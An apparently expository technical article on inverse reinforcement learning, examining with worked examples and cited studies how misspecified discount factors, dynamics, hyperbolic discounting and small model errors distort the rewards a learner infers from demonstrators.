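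Suppose the second state of the two-state problem also lets the agent leave with nothing, and a clumsy agent does this 43% of the time. With the true discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.57 × 2 = 1.03 to this agent, slightly more than taking, which is worth 1. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95, but it has correct values for the advantage of waiting when the agent makes no mistakes (0.8) and for the loss from leaving (2). It therefore calculates the clumsy agent's advantage from waiting as 0.8 − 0.95 × 0.43 × 2 = −0.02 and recommends taking. This advice loses very little, because the mistake comes only one step later. If the mistake came fifty steps later, the learner would weight it by 0.077 instead of 0.005, about fifteen times too much.

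### How the error grows with delay

To measure how the wrong discount factor affects the reward itself, we can exclude potential shaping by allowing only reward functions that give the agent a single reward at the end of an episode. Skalse and Abate mention a similar restriction, that the reward depends only on an episode's final state, as something a learner might know in advance. Suppose also that the demonstrator can always stop immediately and receive zero reward, so that the learner can measure every other reward against zero.

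A payment of c that arrives after k steps of delay is worth γ₂ᵏ × c to the demonstrator. The learner explains the behaviour with a payment c′ for which γ₁ᵏ × c′ is the same amount, so

c′ = (γ₂ / γ₁)ᵏ × c

If the true discount factor is 0.9, the learner multiplies each payment by the following factors.

| Delay in steps | Assumed factor 0.91 | Assumed factor 0.95 | Assumed factor 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
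| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 3.14 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 17.4 |

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the true one is 0.9 infers a payment of 1.89 instead of 2 if the payment is one step away, and 0.13 if it is fifty steps away. At any given delay, the error disappears as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. So when shaping is excluded, a small enough error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the reward, which the theorems show is not true in general.

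The tolerable error in the discount factor depends on the length of a step. If each step is a day, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.999 when the true one is 0.998 will infer only 69% of the true value of a payment a year away.

Errors in the dynamics can compound in the same way. Suppose a demonstrator must complete a series of tasks to receive a payment, and each task fails and ends the episode with probability 0.1. If the learner has the right discount factor but assumes a failure probability of 0.05, it shrinks the payment by the factors in the 0.95 column, with the number of tasks in place of the delay.

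If the learner assumes too high a discount factor, it underestimates all rewards at the same delay by the same factor, so it still compares them correctly. It goes wrong when the timing changes. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9, the learner assumes 0.95, and the demonstrator can take 3 now or 10 after ten steps. The later reward is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.49 now, so the demonstrator waits. The learner infers a later reward of 5.82, which it also values at 5.82 × 0.95¹⁰ = 3.49, so it would wait too. If the later reward now arrives after one step and the immediate alternative rises to 6, the demonstrator values waiting at 9 and still waits. The learner values waiting at 0.95 × 5.82 = 5.53 and takes the 6. Changing the learner's discount factor to 0.9 while keeping the inferred reward would not help. Even in the original choice, the learner would then value waiting at 5.82 × 0.9¹⁰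 = 2.03 and take the 3.

The inferred reward also misdescribes the demonstrator, because the learner mistakes impatience for indifference to later outcomes. Someone who saves little because retirement seems far away would look like someone who doesn't care much about having money in old age.

The largest errors concern rewards that hardly affect behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 2 fifty steps away is worth 0.01 now. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would choose it over nothing 50.3% of the time, and a learner would need about 145,000 decisions to distinguish this from indifference. A learner with the correct discount factor would also learn little about such rewards, but its errors would not be systematic.

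Skalse and Abate suggest that restrictions of this kind might avoid some of their negative results. But, as with state-only rewards, the true reward has to satisfy the restriction, and it wouldn't for a demonstrator who enjoys the journey.

### Why the data do not reveal the discount factor

The derivation of the cancellation also shows why the mistake can go unnoticed. The learner can fit any noisy policy perfectly, whatever discount factor and transition function it assumes. All discount factors therefore fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

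Economists have long known about this problem from dynamic discrete choice models, which describe how people make repeated decisions with lasting consequences and are closely related to the maximal causal entropy model. John Rust showed that choices alone don't determine the discount factor. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that a researcher can recover the rewards after fixing the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice and the value of one reference option. Researchers often choose the discount factor in advance for this reason.

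To learn the discount factor from choices, we need an assumption that links the rewards in different situations. Suppose we know that the demonstrator gets the same prize after one step in one situation and after two steps in another, and that nothing else about the situations matters. If the demonstrator values the prize at 1.8 in the first and 1.62 in the second, the discount factor must be 1.62 / 1.8 = 0.9. A learner that assumed 0.95 would infer a prize of 1.89 from the first situation and 1.80 from the second, and since these should be equal, the mismatch would reveal an error. But if the extra step might be slightly unpleasant, the learner can fit both values at 0.95, with a prize of 1.89 and a reward of −0.09 for the extra step.

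Magnac and Thesmar gave one condition under which the data do determine the discount factor, γ. In 2020, Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord studied assumptions about the rewards themselves, such as that two situations give the same immediate reward. They found that such assumptions generally narrow the discount factor to a finite number of values, but not always to one. For example, getting a payment of 1 after one step instead of two is worth γ − γ² to the demonstrator. If we observe a value of 0.09, the discount factor could be 0.9 or 0.1.

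The alternative is to take the discount factor from other research. Skalse and Abate note that many studies have estimated how fast people discount the future, and that the estimates vary fairly widely. A learner that uses one of these estimates could easily be wrong by more than the 0.05 in the examples above.

### Demonstrators who change their minds

The learner's task is harder still if the demonstrator has no single discount factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that people and other animals discount hyperbolically. A reward at time t then has weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness of the discounting. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

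With k = 1 and time in days, someone offered 10 now or 15 tomorrow will take the 10, because 15 tomorrow is worth only 7.5. If the choice is instead between 10 in thirty days and 15 in thirty-one days, the values are 10/31 = 0.32 and 15/32 = 0.47, so the person prefers to wait for the 15. But when the thirtieth day comes, the person will take the 10. A k of 1 is steep, since it halves the value of anything delayed by a day, but smaller values of k also cause reversals. Exponential discounting never does, because an extra day multiplies the value by the same factor whenever it comes, and Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that no other form of discounting avoids reversals.

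A learner can't explain both choices if it assumes exponential discounting and a reward for each sum that doesn't depend on when it arrives. Taking 10 today implies that γ times the reward for the 15 is less than the reward for the 10, while waiting for the 15 next month implies the opposite. A learner with a noisy model can treat one of the choices as a mistake. If the reward may depend on the date, the learner can also conclude that 10 is worth more than usual today.

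Skalse and Abate give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy the benefits for 30. Going home at any point gives 0. If the rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so buying seems worthwhile. After buying, exercising is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so continuing is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and the person would rather go home.

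What this person will do depends on how they plan. Someone who sticks to their decisions will exercise. A naive planner, who doesn't foresee the change of mind, will buy the membership and go home, which is the worst outcome. A sophisticated planner expects the change and doesn't buy. The best policy is no longer obvious either, because the person's judgement before buying conflicts with their judgement afterwards. Skalse and Abate therefore define three behavioural models for such agents. Most of their results assume that every episode ends, because in a task that never ends the hyperbolic weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity.

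They conclude that, in general, the behaviour of such agents isn't enough to identify the correct optimal policy, even when the learner has the right behavioural model and uses the reward in the environment where it was learned. Ambiguity was harmless under the same conditions for exponential discounters on the two noisy models.

We can see why from another reward function that fits the naive gym-goer. Suppose buying gives 1, exercising gives −1, and exercising brings no benefits. At the start, the best plan is to buy and go home, which is worth 1. After buying, exercising is worth −1. These values are the same as before, so under either reward function a naive planner with β = 1 would buy 73% of the time and then exercise 27% of the time. But the person with the original reward function wants at the start to become somebody who exercises, while the person with this one just likes having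 a membership, so a machine that helped both to exercise would benefit only the first.

This couldn't happen with exponential discounting, because the choice after buying would also show what the person had wanted beforehand. We could tell the two people apart by offering them a choice at the start between a membership that commits them to exercising and one that doesn't allow them to exercise. That would be a new environment, and observing the old one for longer wouldn't help.

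### Inferring preferences from people who give in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting. They were worried about cases like a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats every departure from the best choice as random noise might predict this person's behaviour very well and still infer that they want to smoke.

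The learner models many possible demonstrators, who differ in what they want, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are and whether they are naive or sophisticated. It starts with a uniform prior over a bounded range for each of these quantities and updates them jointly from the observed actions. The naive and sophisticated models differ only in how the agent predicts its own later choices when planning. A naive agent evaluates those choices with the discounting that applies from the present, while a sophisticated agent evaluates them as it will when the time comes.

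The demonstrator in their examples walks through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting at close range. An agent called Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. This route makes no sense for somebody who consistently prefers either place. The learner concludes either that Alice's choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café enough to set off towards it, but not enough to resist the donuts when she passes them.

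In another example, the agent eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, while a model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts. Both use the same three observations, so they disagree only because their assumptions differ. A probability of 0.59 is not much above even, and it would be higher if the prior gave less weight to very noisy agents. The example shows that allowing for temptation can reverse an inference, but three observations aren't enough to establish which inference is right.

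To test whether such inferences are plausible, Evans and colleagues showed routes like Alice's to 120 people, who had already seen the agent go to the café twice. They also showed the route of a sophisticated agent, Beth, who takes a longer way to the café to avoid the donut shop. People gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret one another. It is weaker evidence that the interpretations are correct, because the agents were fictional and had no real preferences to check against.

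Evans and colleagues also let the demonstrator have false beliefs, which cause the same problem as wrong dynamics. A demonstrator plans with the transition function it believes in, so a learner that knows the environment perfectly can still have a misspecified model if it assumes that the demonstrator does too. Suppose there is also a noodle shop, which is closed, and an agent takes Beth's longer route. The agent may be avoiding the donuts, or it may want noodles and not know that the shop is closed. The route is evidence that the agent likes noodles if it probably believes the shop is open, but if it knows the shop is closed, the route is not evidence about whether it likes noodles.

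## Small errors in the observed behaviour, and what worst-case results show

A wrong discount factor and a false belief about a closed noodle shop are known kinds of error. More often, a researcher knows only that a model predicts people's choices closely, perhaps to within one percentage point, and doesn't know what causes the remaining error. A learner that estimates the demonstrator's policy from limited observations makes similar small errors. Ideally, a model that is always nearly right about behaviour would always lead to a nearly right reward.

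### When similar behaviour implies similar rewards

Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model g a δ-perturbation of f if the two models differ but, for every reward function, give policies at most δ apart. The distance between policies can be the Euclidean distance between their probabilities. The model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if a learner that assumes f infers a reward within a distance ε of the true one whenever the demonstrator follows any δ-perturbation g whose policies f could also produce.

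The two models must be close for every reward function, so some errors that look small are not small perturbations. In a single choice between two actions, changing β from 1 to 1.01 never moves a probability by more than about 0.2 percentage points, whereas changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.91 can move one by almost any amount. In the two-state problem with the shaped rewards of 1, 90 and −98, the demonstrator waits 69% of the time when the discount factor is 0.9 and 46% when it is 0.91. With a potential of 1,000 instead of 100, the 46% falls to about 0.01%.

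Skalse and Abate prove that a model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation exactly when reward functions more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart. They call such a model "separating".

To see why this is enough, suppose the true reward is R₂ and the learner infers R₁, so that f(R₁) = g(R₂). Because g is a perturbation of f, the policy g(R₂) is within δ of f(R₂), so f(R₁) is also within δ of f(R₂). If f is separating, R₁ and R₂ are therefore within ε of each other.

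To see why it is necessary, suppose two reward functions are more than ε apart but their policies are within δ. We can then define a g that agrees with f everywhere, except that a demonstrator with the first reward function behaves like one with the second. This g is a δ-perturbation, and the learner infers the second reward when the first is true. (If the two policies are identical, the learner can't tell the rewards apart even when f is correct.)

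### Demonstrators who hardly care

Suppose two people each press one of two buttons, which ends the episode. The first person has a reward of 0.01 for the first button and −0.01 for the second, and the second person has the reverse. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the first person presses the first button with probability 0.505, and the second person presses it with probability 0.495.

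A thousand observations aren't enough to tell the two people apart. The first person will press the first button about 505 times, give or take 16, and has a 36% chance of pressing it fewer than 500 times. It would take about 38,000 decisions before the 95% confidence interval typically ruled out indifference. Yet the STARC distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum, because their preferences are opposite and the distance ignores the scale of a reward.

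The two policies are 0.014 apart, and smaller rewards would bring them as close together as we like. The same happens with any continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which a small enough change to the rewards makes only a small change to the policy. Both noisy models are continuous. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model is separating for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0.

The optimality model isn't, because a perfect demonstrator who prefers the first button by 0.02 will press it every time. But this is little advantage, because the model can't account for even one mistaken press.

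The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all small perturbations, but some of them are harmless. In the button problem, using a β of 1.01 instead of 1 is a small perturbation that leaves the policy order unchanged. The guarantee fails because another small perturbation might swap the people who barely prefer the first button with those who barely prefer the second.

### Whether a minimum size of reward would help

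Skalse and Abate accept that this example isn't very worrying by itself, because rewards so close to zero describe people who barely care what happens, and such rewards are unlikely. But they prove that the problem remains even if every reward function must have a certain minimum length, or if all are normalised to the same length, because potential shaping can make a reward function longer without changing how it ranks policies.

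The proof takes a reward function R that is at right angles to every reward that treats all policies alike. It multiplies R by a small positive number to get a very weak preference, and by the corresponding negative number to get the opposite preference. It then adds the same large shaping reward to both. Shaping does not change how either reward ranks policies, so the two are still a distance of 1 apart. By Pythagoras's theorem, they also have the same length, and making the shaping reward larger can increase that length to whatever the rule requires.

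In the button problem, a potential of −7.07 on the only state adds 7.07 to both rewards. The first person's rewards become 7.08 and 7.06, and the second person's become 7.06 and 7.08. Both pairs have a length of 10. The two people still prefer opposite buttons by 0.02, and their behaviour is unchanged.

This shows that a minimum length is the wrong restriction, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. We could instead set a minimum for the length that remains after removing shaping and redistribution, which would exclude people who are almost indifferent between all policies. We would also need a maximum, because two demonstrators with different rewards can have nearly identical policies even when neither is close to indifferent. For example, rewards of 200, 180 and 0 for three actions are 0.82 apart from rewards of 200, 0 and 180, but at β = 1 both demonstrators take the first action except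 about twice in a billion decisions.

With both limits in place, the two noisy models are separating, meaning that for any ε there is a small enough δ. Skalse and Abate don't state this, but it follows from their other results. Noisy behaviour determines the reward apart from shaping and redistribution, and a continuous one-to-one function on a closed and bounded set has a continuous inverse. The required δ may be very small, though, and the argument gives no formula for it.

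### How much reward the learner can lose

If the learner confuses the two people in the button problem, it presses the wrong button and loses 0.02. That is the whole difference between the best and the worst outcome, so its regret is as large as possible relative to the range of the reward, though almost nothing in absolute terms. STARC distances bound only the relative regret.

Skalse and Abate don't draw this distinction when they discuss perturbations, but a bound on the absolute loss follows from the Boltzmann-rational formula. Suppose there are n actions and every observed probability is within δ of what the formula gives. A learner that plans in the training environment takes the most frequent action in each state. The truly best action has a probability of at least 1/n, and the chosen action can be at most 2δ less likely, so each decision loses at most

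−log(1 − 2nδ) / β

as long as 2nδ is below 1. With two actions, β = 1 and errors of one percentage point, this is 0.041. In a task that never ends, the total loss is at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much, or 0.41 at γ = 0.9.

Whether that is small depends on β. At β = 0.01 the limit is 4.1 per decision instead of 0.041, so a small error in the data can still be harmful if the demonstrator is bad at an important decision.

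The bound also applies only in the training environment. Suppose the first button wins a prize worth 1, the second incurs a penalty of 1, and each works only one time in a hundred. The average rewards are 0.01 and −0.01, so the behaviour is the same as before. If the learner infers the opposite preference and then moves to an environment where the buttons always work, it will get −1 instead of 1 with every press, a loss of 2.

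Errors in the discount factor are different because the absolute loss need not shrink with the error. However small the error, enough shaping can make the learner take instead of wait, which loses about 0.8. Observing the demonstrator for longer would reduce a perturbation due to sampling, but it would not limit the shaping.

### Ruling out some of the rewards

Skalse and Abate consider whether their negative results depend on unusual true rewards. The results for perturbations might, because their proofs rely on demonstrators who are almost indifferent. For errors in the discount factor or the dynamics, an assumption about the true reward alone doesn't help, because for every true reward there is a very different reward that fits the same data.

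A good rule for choosing among the rewards that fit does not help the learner either, since no choice is close to two rewards that are far apart. To change the result, we have to restrict both what the demonstrator might want and what the learner may infer.

Positive results generally survive such a restriction. If a model tolerates some error for all reward functions, it also tolerates it for any smaller set, provided the set still contains a reward that explains each policy the learner might see. (The learner that knew the prize was worth either 2 or 3 didn't meet this condition.)

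Some negative results disappear if the possible rewards are restricted, and Skalse and Abate suggest allowing only rewards that are non-zero for a single transition. In the two-state problem, where the demonstrator waits 69% of the time, three such rewards fit: −0.8 for taking, 0.8 for waiting, or 0.89 for collecting. The restriction leaves some ambiguity, but all three rewards favour waiting at every discount factor, so changing the discount factor can't reverse the learner's choice.

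The restriction must also be true, but it is false in this case. As with state-only rewards, the learner would wait even at discount factors below 0.5, where the true rewards favour taking.

Even with a true restriction, a wrong discount factor usually remains harmful. A Boltzmann-rational learner gets the policy order right only if the demonstrator's behaviour still fits the assumed model with a different β. Suppose a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 1 makes one choice between payments that all arrive after ten steps. To a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95, the demonstrator looks like one with β = 0.58, so the learner ranks the payments correctly. But if some payments arrive after one step and others after ten, the first group looks like β = 0.95 and the second like β = 0.58, so no single β explains both.

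#### Planning for the worst case

A cautious learner might avoid choosing one reward and instead look for the policy whose largest possible loss, over all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, is smallest. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which this approach provides no guidance. The learner has watched a perfect demonstrator in one environment and has to act in another. For every policy in the new environment, some reward that fits the demonstrations makes the loss as large as we like, so all policies are equally bad in the worst case. Bounding the rewards fixes this.

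The two-state problem shows how important the bound is. Let c be the unknown reward for collecting. The behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9 implies that waiting is worth 0.8 more than taking, whatever c is. At 0.91, it is worth 0.8 + 0.01c more.

- If c can be anything, both waiting and taking have an unlimited worst-case loss.
- If c is between −50 and 50, the difference is between 0.3 and 1.3, and waiting is always better.
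- If c is between −200 and 200, the difference is between −1.2 and 2.8, so waiting could be a mistake.

In the last case, taking the centroid, or average point, of the range can still give an answer. If all values of c in this range are equally likely, the average difference is 0.8 in favour of waiting. But that answer depends on where the range is centred as well as on the data.

### Putting probabilities on the rewards

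All of these theorems require a guarantee to hold for every reward function that the theory allows. Skalse and Abate also sketch a version that permits exceptions. Suppose the true reward comes from a known probability distribution, and we choose a set of likely rewards that contains it 95% of the time. If the learner always picks a reward from this set when one fits, and its model tolerates the error in question on this set, the inferred reward will be close to the true one with at least 95% probability. The likely rewards might be the simple ones, for instance, or the ones that are zero almost everywhere.

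Small errors in the observed behaviour can have little effect on average. Suppose the difference in reward between the two buttons is normally distributed across the population, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An error of one percentage point in the observed probability can reverse the inferred preference only if the true difference is between -0.04 and 0.04, which is the case for about 3% of people. Averaged over everyone, the learner loses at most 0.0006 in reward per decision.

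For the discount factor, the answer depends on the distribution from which the learner picks c. Suppose it picks c at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0, then has to plan at 0.91. It will wrongly take if c is below −80, which practically never happens with a standard deviation of 10 but happens about 21% of the time with a standard deviation of 100. Even unlimited data would not change these figures, because the demonstrator's behaviour at 0.9 carries no information about c.

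### What happens with limited data

Skalse and Abate note that their analysis covers only environments with finitely many states and actions and a single agent that can see the whole state, and that most of it assumes unlimited data. They also call their definition of regret quite strong, and suggest that a more permissive distance between rewards might support weaker but still useful guarantees.

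Recent work on limited data uses other measures of error. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) use the maximal causal entropy model of demonstrators, with rewards that are bounded, weighted sums of known features. They weight each error in the reward by how strongly behaviour responds to it, so errors that hardly affect behaviour count for little. This weighted squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the unsquared error takes four times as many demonstrations. They also prove that when the model is correct and the dynamics are deterministic, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

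Confusing the two people in the button problem gives a squared error of only 0.0004 by this measure, but the largest possible error by the STARC distance. With a thousand observations, a typical squared error is about 0.001, so the learner can't reliably tell the two people apart. Under this theory, the failure is minor, which fits the tiny amount of reward at stake.

Villin and colleagues also measure the learner's loss without dividing by the range of the reward. This helps explain how their loss can shrink in proportion to 1/n while Skalse and Abate find no guarantee. Near the best policy, the loss is roughly proportional to the squared error in the reward.

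Neither set of results shows that a false model is safe. Villin and colleagues find that a slightly wrong rationality parameter adds a loss that grows at most with the square of the relative error, so doubling the error from 10% to 20% quadruples the bound. No amount of data removes this loss. A wrong rationality parameter preserves the policy order, but the loss still arises because their analysis counts the entropy bonus as part of the return. The learner copies the demonstrator's degree of randomness, which isn't the best degree under the parameter it assumes.

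The guarantees of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also cover demonstrators who don't fit the assumed model. In that case, the learned reward approaches whichever allowed reward fits the behaviour best, which may be far from the true one. For the demonstrator who waits out of habit, more demonstrations only bring the estimate closer to the false value of 0.8.

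## Measured effects of a wrong model of the demonstrator

The theorems establish how badly a learner can go wrong, but measuring how badly it usually does requires a demonstrator whose true reward is known. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that this is hard with people, because a researcher can't choose a person's biases and can't find out their true reward without already assuming some model of how people behave or report what they want. Most experiments therefore use simulated demonstrators. The main alternative is to give people a task with a stated goal and assume they pursue it.

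### A limit on the error in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a more accurate model of the demonstrator leads to a more accurate reward. Their learner describes the reward by a few parameters, θ, and picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely under its model of the demonstrator. They measure error in the reward as the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred and true θ. They measure error in the model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions the demonstrator takes. The divergence is zero when the assumed policy matches the true one.

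The first result is negative and applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any divergence, however small, and any set of observations, there is a demonstrator who stays within that divergence of the learner's model in every state but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones.

In their example, a demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring high numbers if θ is near 1 and low ones if θ is near 0. The learner sees it pick 1 once and infers that θ is near 1. But θ is actually near 0, and the demonstrator also favours a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the demonstrator picks a number from it only about three times in 10,000, and its divergence from the learner's model is about 0.006.

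Hong and colleagues require the observed action to be the demonstrator's most likely one, so that the result doesn't depend on bad luck. With continuous actions, this requirement excludes less bad luck than it seems to, because the number 1 has the highest probability density but the demonstrator still picks something outside the interval 99.97% of the time. The construction also requires the habit to fall exactly where the observed data happen to be. Hong and colleagues call it adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice, which seems right.

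Their second result is a guarantee. With D for the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, they claim that the expected squared error is at most

(2 / c) × D

The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. As θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The fit therefore gets worse at an increasing rate as θ moves away from its best value.

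The last step of their proof drops a term that could have the wrong sign, but with unlimited data a shorter argument gives the same bound. The learner's model fits best at the inferred parameters, so the curvature makes its fit at the true parameters worse by at least c/2 times the squared error. But the fit at the true parameters is exactly D short of perfect, so it is at most D worse than the model's best fit. Rearranging gives the bound. This argument also needs the condition to hold only for the learner's model, where the researcher can check it, and not for the demonstrator's real behaviour.

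Suppose the learner in the two-state problem knows that the reward is 1 for taking and 0 for waiting, and has to infer only the prize, which is between 0 and 4. It assumes a discount factor of 0.95, but the demonstrator's is 0.9. When the true prize is 2, the demonstrator waits 69.0% of the time, while the learner's model predicts 71.1% for the same prize, a divergence of 0.0011. Over this range of prizes c is 0.049, so the bound guarantees an estimate within 0.21 of the true prize. The learner infers 1.89, an error of 0.11.

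### Three objections to the bound

Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a unique best-fitting reward, that it leaves strong log-concavity mostly unexamined, and that Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how different two rewards are.

The most serious problem with the bound is its assumption of a unique best fit. Suppose the learner also has to infer the reward for waiting. At its assumed discount factor, raising that reward by 0.95 and lowering the prize by 1 leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. The fit is flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. The same is true whenever the learner's rewards allow potential shaping. Hong and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate subject, but in Skalse and Abate's theorems a wrong discount factor does harm only through ambiguity. The bound and the theorems don't conflict, because they concern learners with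 different freedom in choosing a reward.

Log-concavity can also fail when the learner has only one number to infer. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. As θ rises from 0 to 10, going up becomes less attractive and then more so, and the same behaviour in that cell fits both θ = 2 and θ = 8. The condition as they state it fails even in their own test environments, because an agent trapped in lava can expect the same reward whatever it does, so its actions there carry no information about θ. The failure in lava is harmless because the shorter argument only needs the curvature to hold on average over the data.

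Rewards that are close in Euclidean distance can still rank policies in opposite orders, so the objection to this measure is partly right. But if the inferred reward is within e of the true one on every transition, a planner with the right discount factor loses at most 2e/(1 − γ), whatever the dynamics. Hong and colleagues avoid measuring lost reward because a new environment could amplify a small error. This bound limits the amplification, although at γ = 0.98 it still allows a loss of up to 100e.

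Their bounds for particular biases are too loose to be useful. If the demonstrator's discount factor differs from the assumed one, they show that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference in discount factors) / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. For comparison, D can't exceed 4.6 if the learner's model gives every action a probability of at least 1%.

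When a learner infers only a few numbers, each of which clearly affects behaviour, a model that predicts behaviour nearly correctly is still guaranteed to lead to a nearly correct reward. Hong and colleagues also say that refining the model will steadily improve the reward, but the bound only implies that the largest possible error falls. The actual error could still rise from one refinement to the next.

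### Tests with grids and a landing game

Hong and colleagues then tested whether ordinary biases cause large errors. They built three grids of 8 by 4 cells, each with a distant goal worth 3, some lava, and a nearer waypoint. An agent that enters the lava or the waypoint gets stuck there, and from then on receives a reward of 0 in the lava or 1 at the waypoint. Moves go in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner knows everything except the value of the goal, which it picks from 64 values between 1 and 4.

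Some of the simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal past the lava when the waypoint was the safer choice. Others used too low a discount factor and settled for the waypoint. The learner assumed the demonstrators had neither bias. In all three grids, its error grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the real and assumed policies, and small divergences came with small errors.

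Skalse and Abate prove that these kinds of error can be arbitrarily harmful. The errors did little harm here because the learner could only adjust the value of one goal. It could not add a large reward in one place and subtract it in another, which is the mechanism behind the theorems. The result is closer to the earlier case of a single reward at the end of an episode, where a slightly wrong discount factor causes a slightly wrong estimate.

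The second environment was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position, as a fraction of screen width, from 10,000 observed actions. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged how strongly their engines pushed them sideways. Others were partly trained reinforcement learning agents. Again, smaller errors in the learner's model of the pilot went with smaller errors in the inferred reward.

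Unlike people, the half-trained pilots don't improve while the learner is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) identifies the assumption that a person's policy stays fixed as a general limitation of earlier work on learning from imperfect people.

Hong and colleagues also collected landing attempts from ten people, using simplified controls. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten players and used it as the demonstrator. They had the learner model the demonstrator as a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal pilot, and varied the proportions. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the imitation policy's share of the mixture grew.

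This is evidence that a real human bias need not produce a badly wrong reward. But the experiment's design favours a good result. When the human share is 100%, the learner's model matches the demonstrator exactly, so only sampling error remains. Increasing the share also moves the model directly towards the truth. At 50%, the model gives every action at least half its true probability, which keeps the divergence to at most log 2, or about 0.69. Adding known biases to a model one at a time offers no such guarantee. The experiment also uses the average behaviour of ten people pursuing a goal set by the game, so it provides little evidence about inferring what one person wants.

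### Treating a bias as noise

In Hong and colleagues' last experiment, the learner's model got gradually closer to the demonstrator. Chan and colleagues tested a learner that ignores a bias altogether and treats every departure from the best choice as random noise. They simulated eight kinds of imperfect demonstrator by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time.

| Departure from perfect planning | What the simulated demonstrator does |
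|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Chooses better actions more often, but not always |
| Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as even more likely than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the probability of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Responds less than proportionally to large gains and losses, and may give losses extra weight |
| Extremal | Cares about the best moment of an experience instead of the total |
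| Myopic discounting | Uses too low a discount factor |
| Myopic planning | Looks only a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and more slowly later |

The main tests used 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of each candidate exactly, so none of its errors came from approximation. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. A learner that is certain of the truth scores 0, and one that gives all 64 candidates equal probability scores 4.16.

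When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, its inferences about biased demonstrators were much worse than with the correct model. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior. The same comparison in a driving simulator gave a similar result. The results depended far more on whether the learner modelled the bias correctly than on which bias the demonstrator had.

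In the two-state problem, data can make a learner worse off. Suppose the prize is 2, but the demonstrator looks only at immediate rewards and so takes every time. The learner knows that taking gives 1 and waiting gives 0, thinks the prize is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, and assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Under this model, a demonstrator would take 63% of the time if the prize were 0.5, but only 31% of the time if it were 2. After seeing the demonstrator take ten times in a row, the learner gives the true prize a probability of about 1 in 1,300, and its log loss rises from 0.7 to 7.2. A learner that knew how short-sighted the demonstrator was would have learned nothing about the prize and stayed at 0.7.

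The high β probably caused part of the measured damage. At β = 0.1, the learner in this example would end with a log loss of 1.1 instead of 7.2, which agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Chan and colleagues' comparison shows how harmful it is to be confident in the wrong model, but a learner with a well-chosen β might have done considerably better.

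Log loss is also a strict measure if the learned reward is only needed for planning. A learner that confuses two candidate rewards with the same optimal policy gets a bad score but loses no reward in the training environment.

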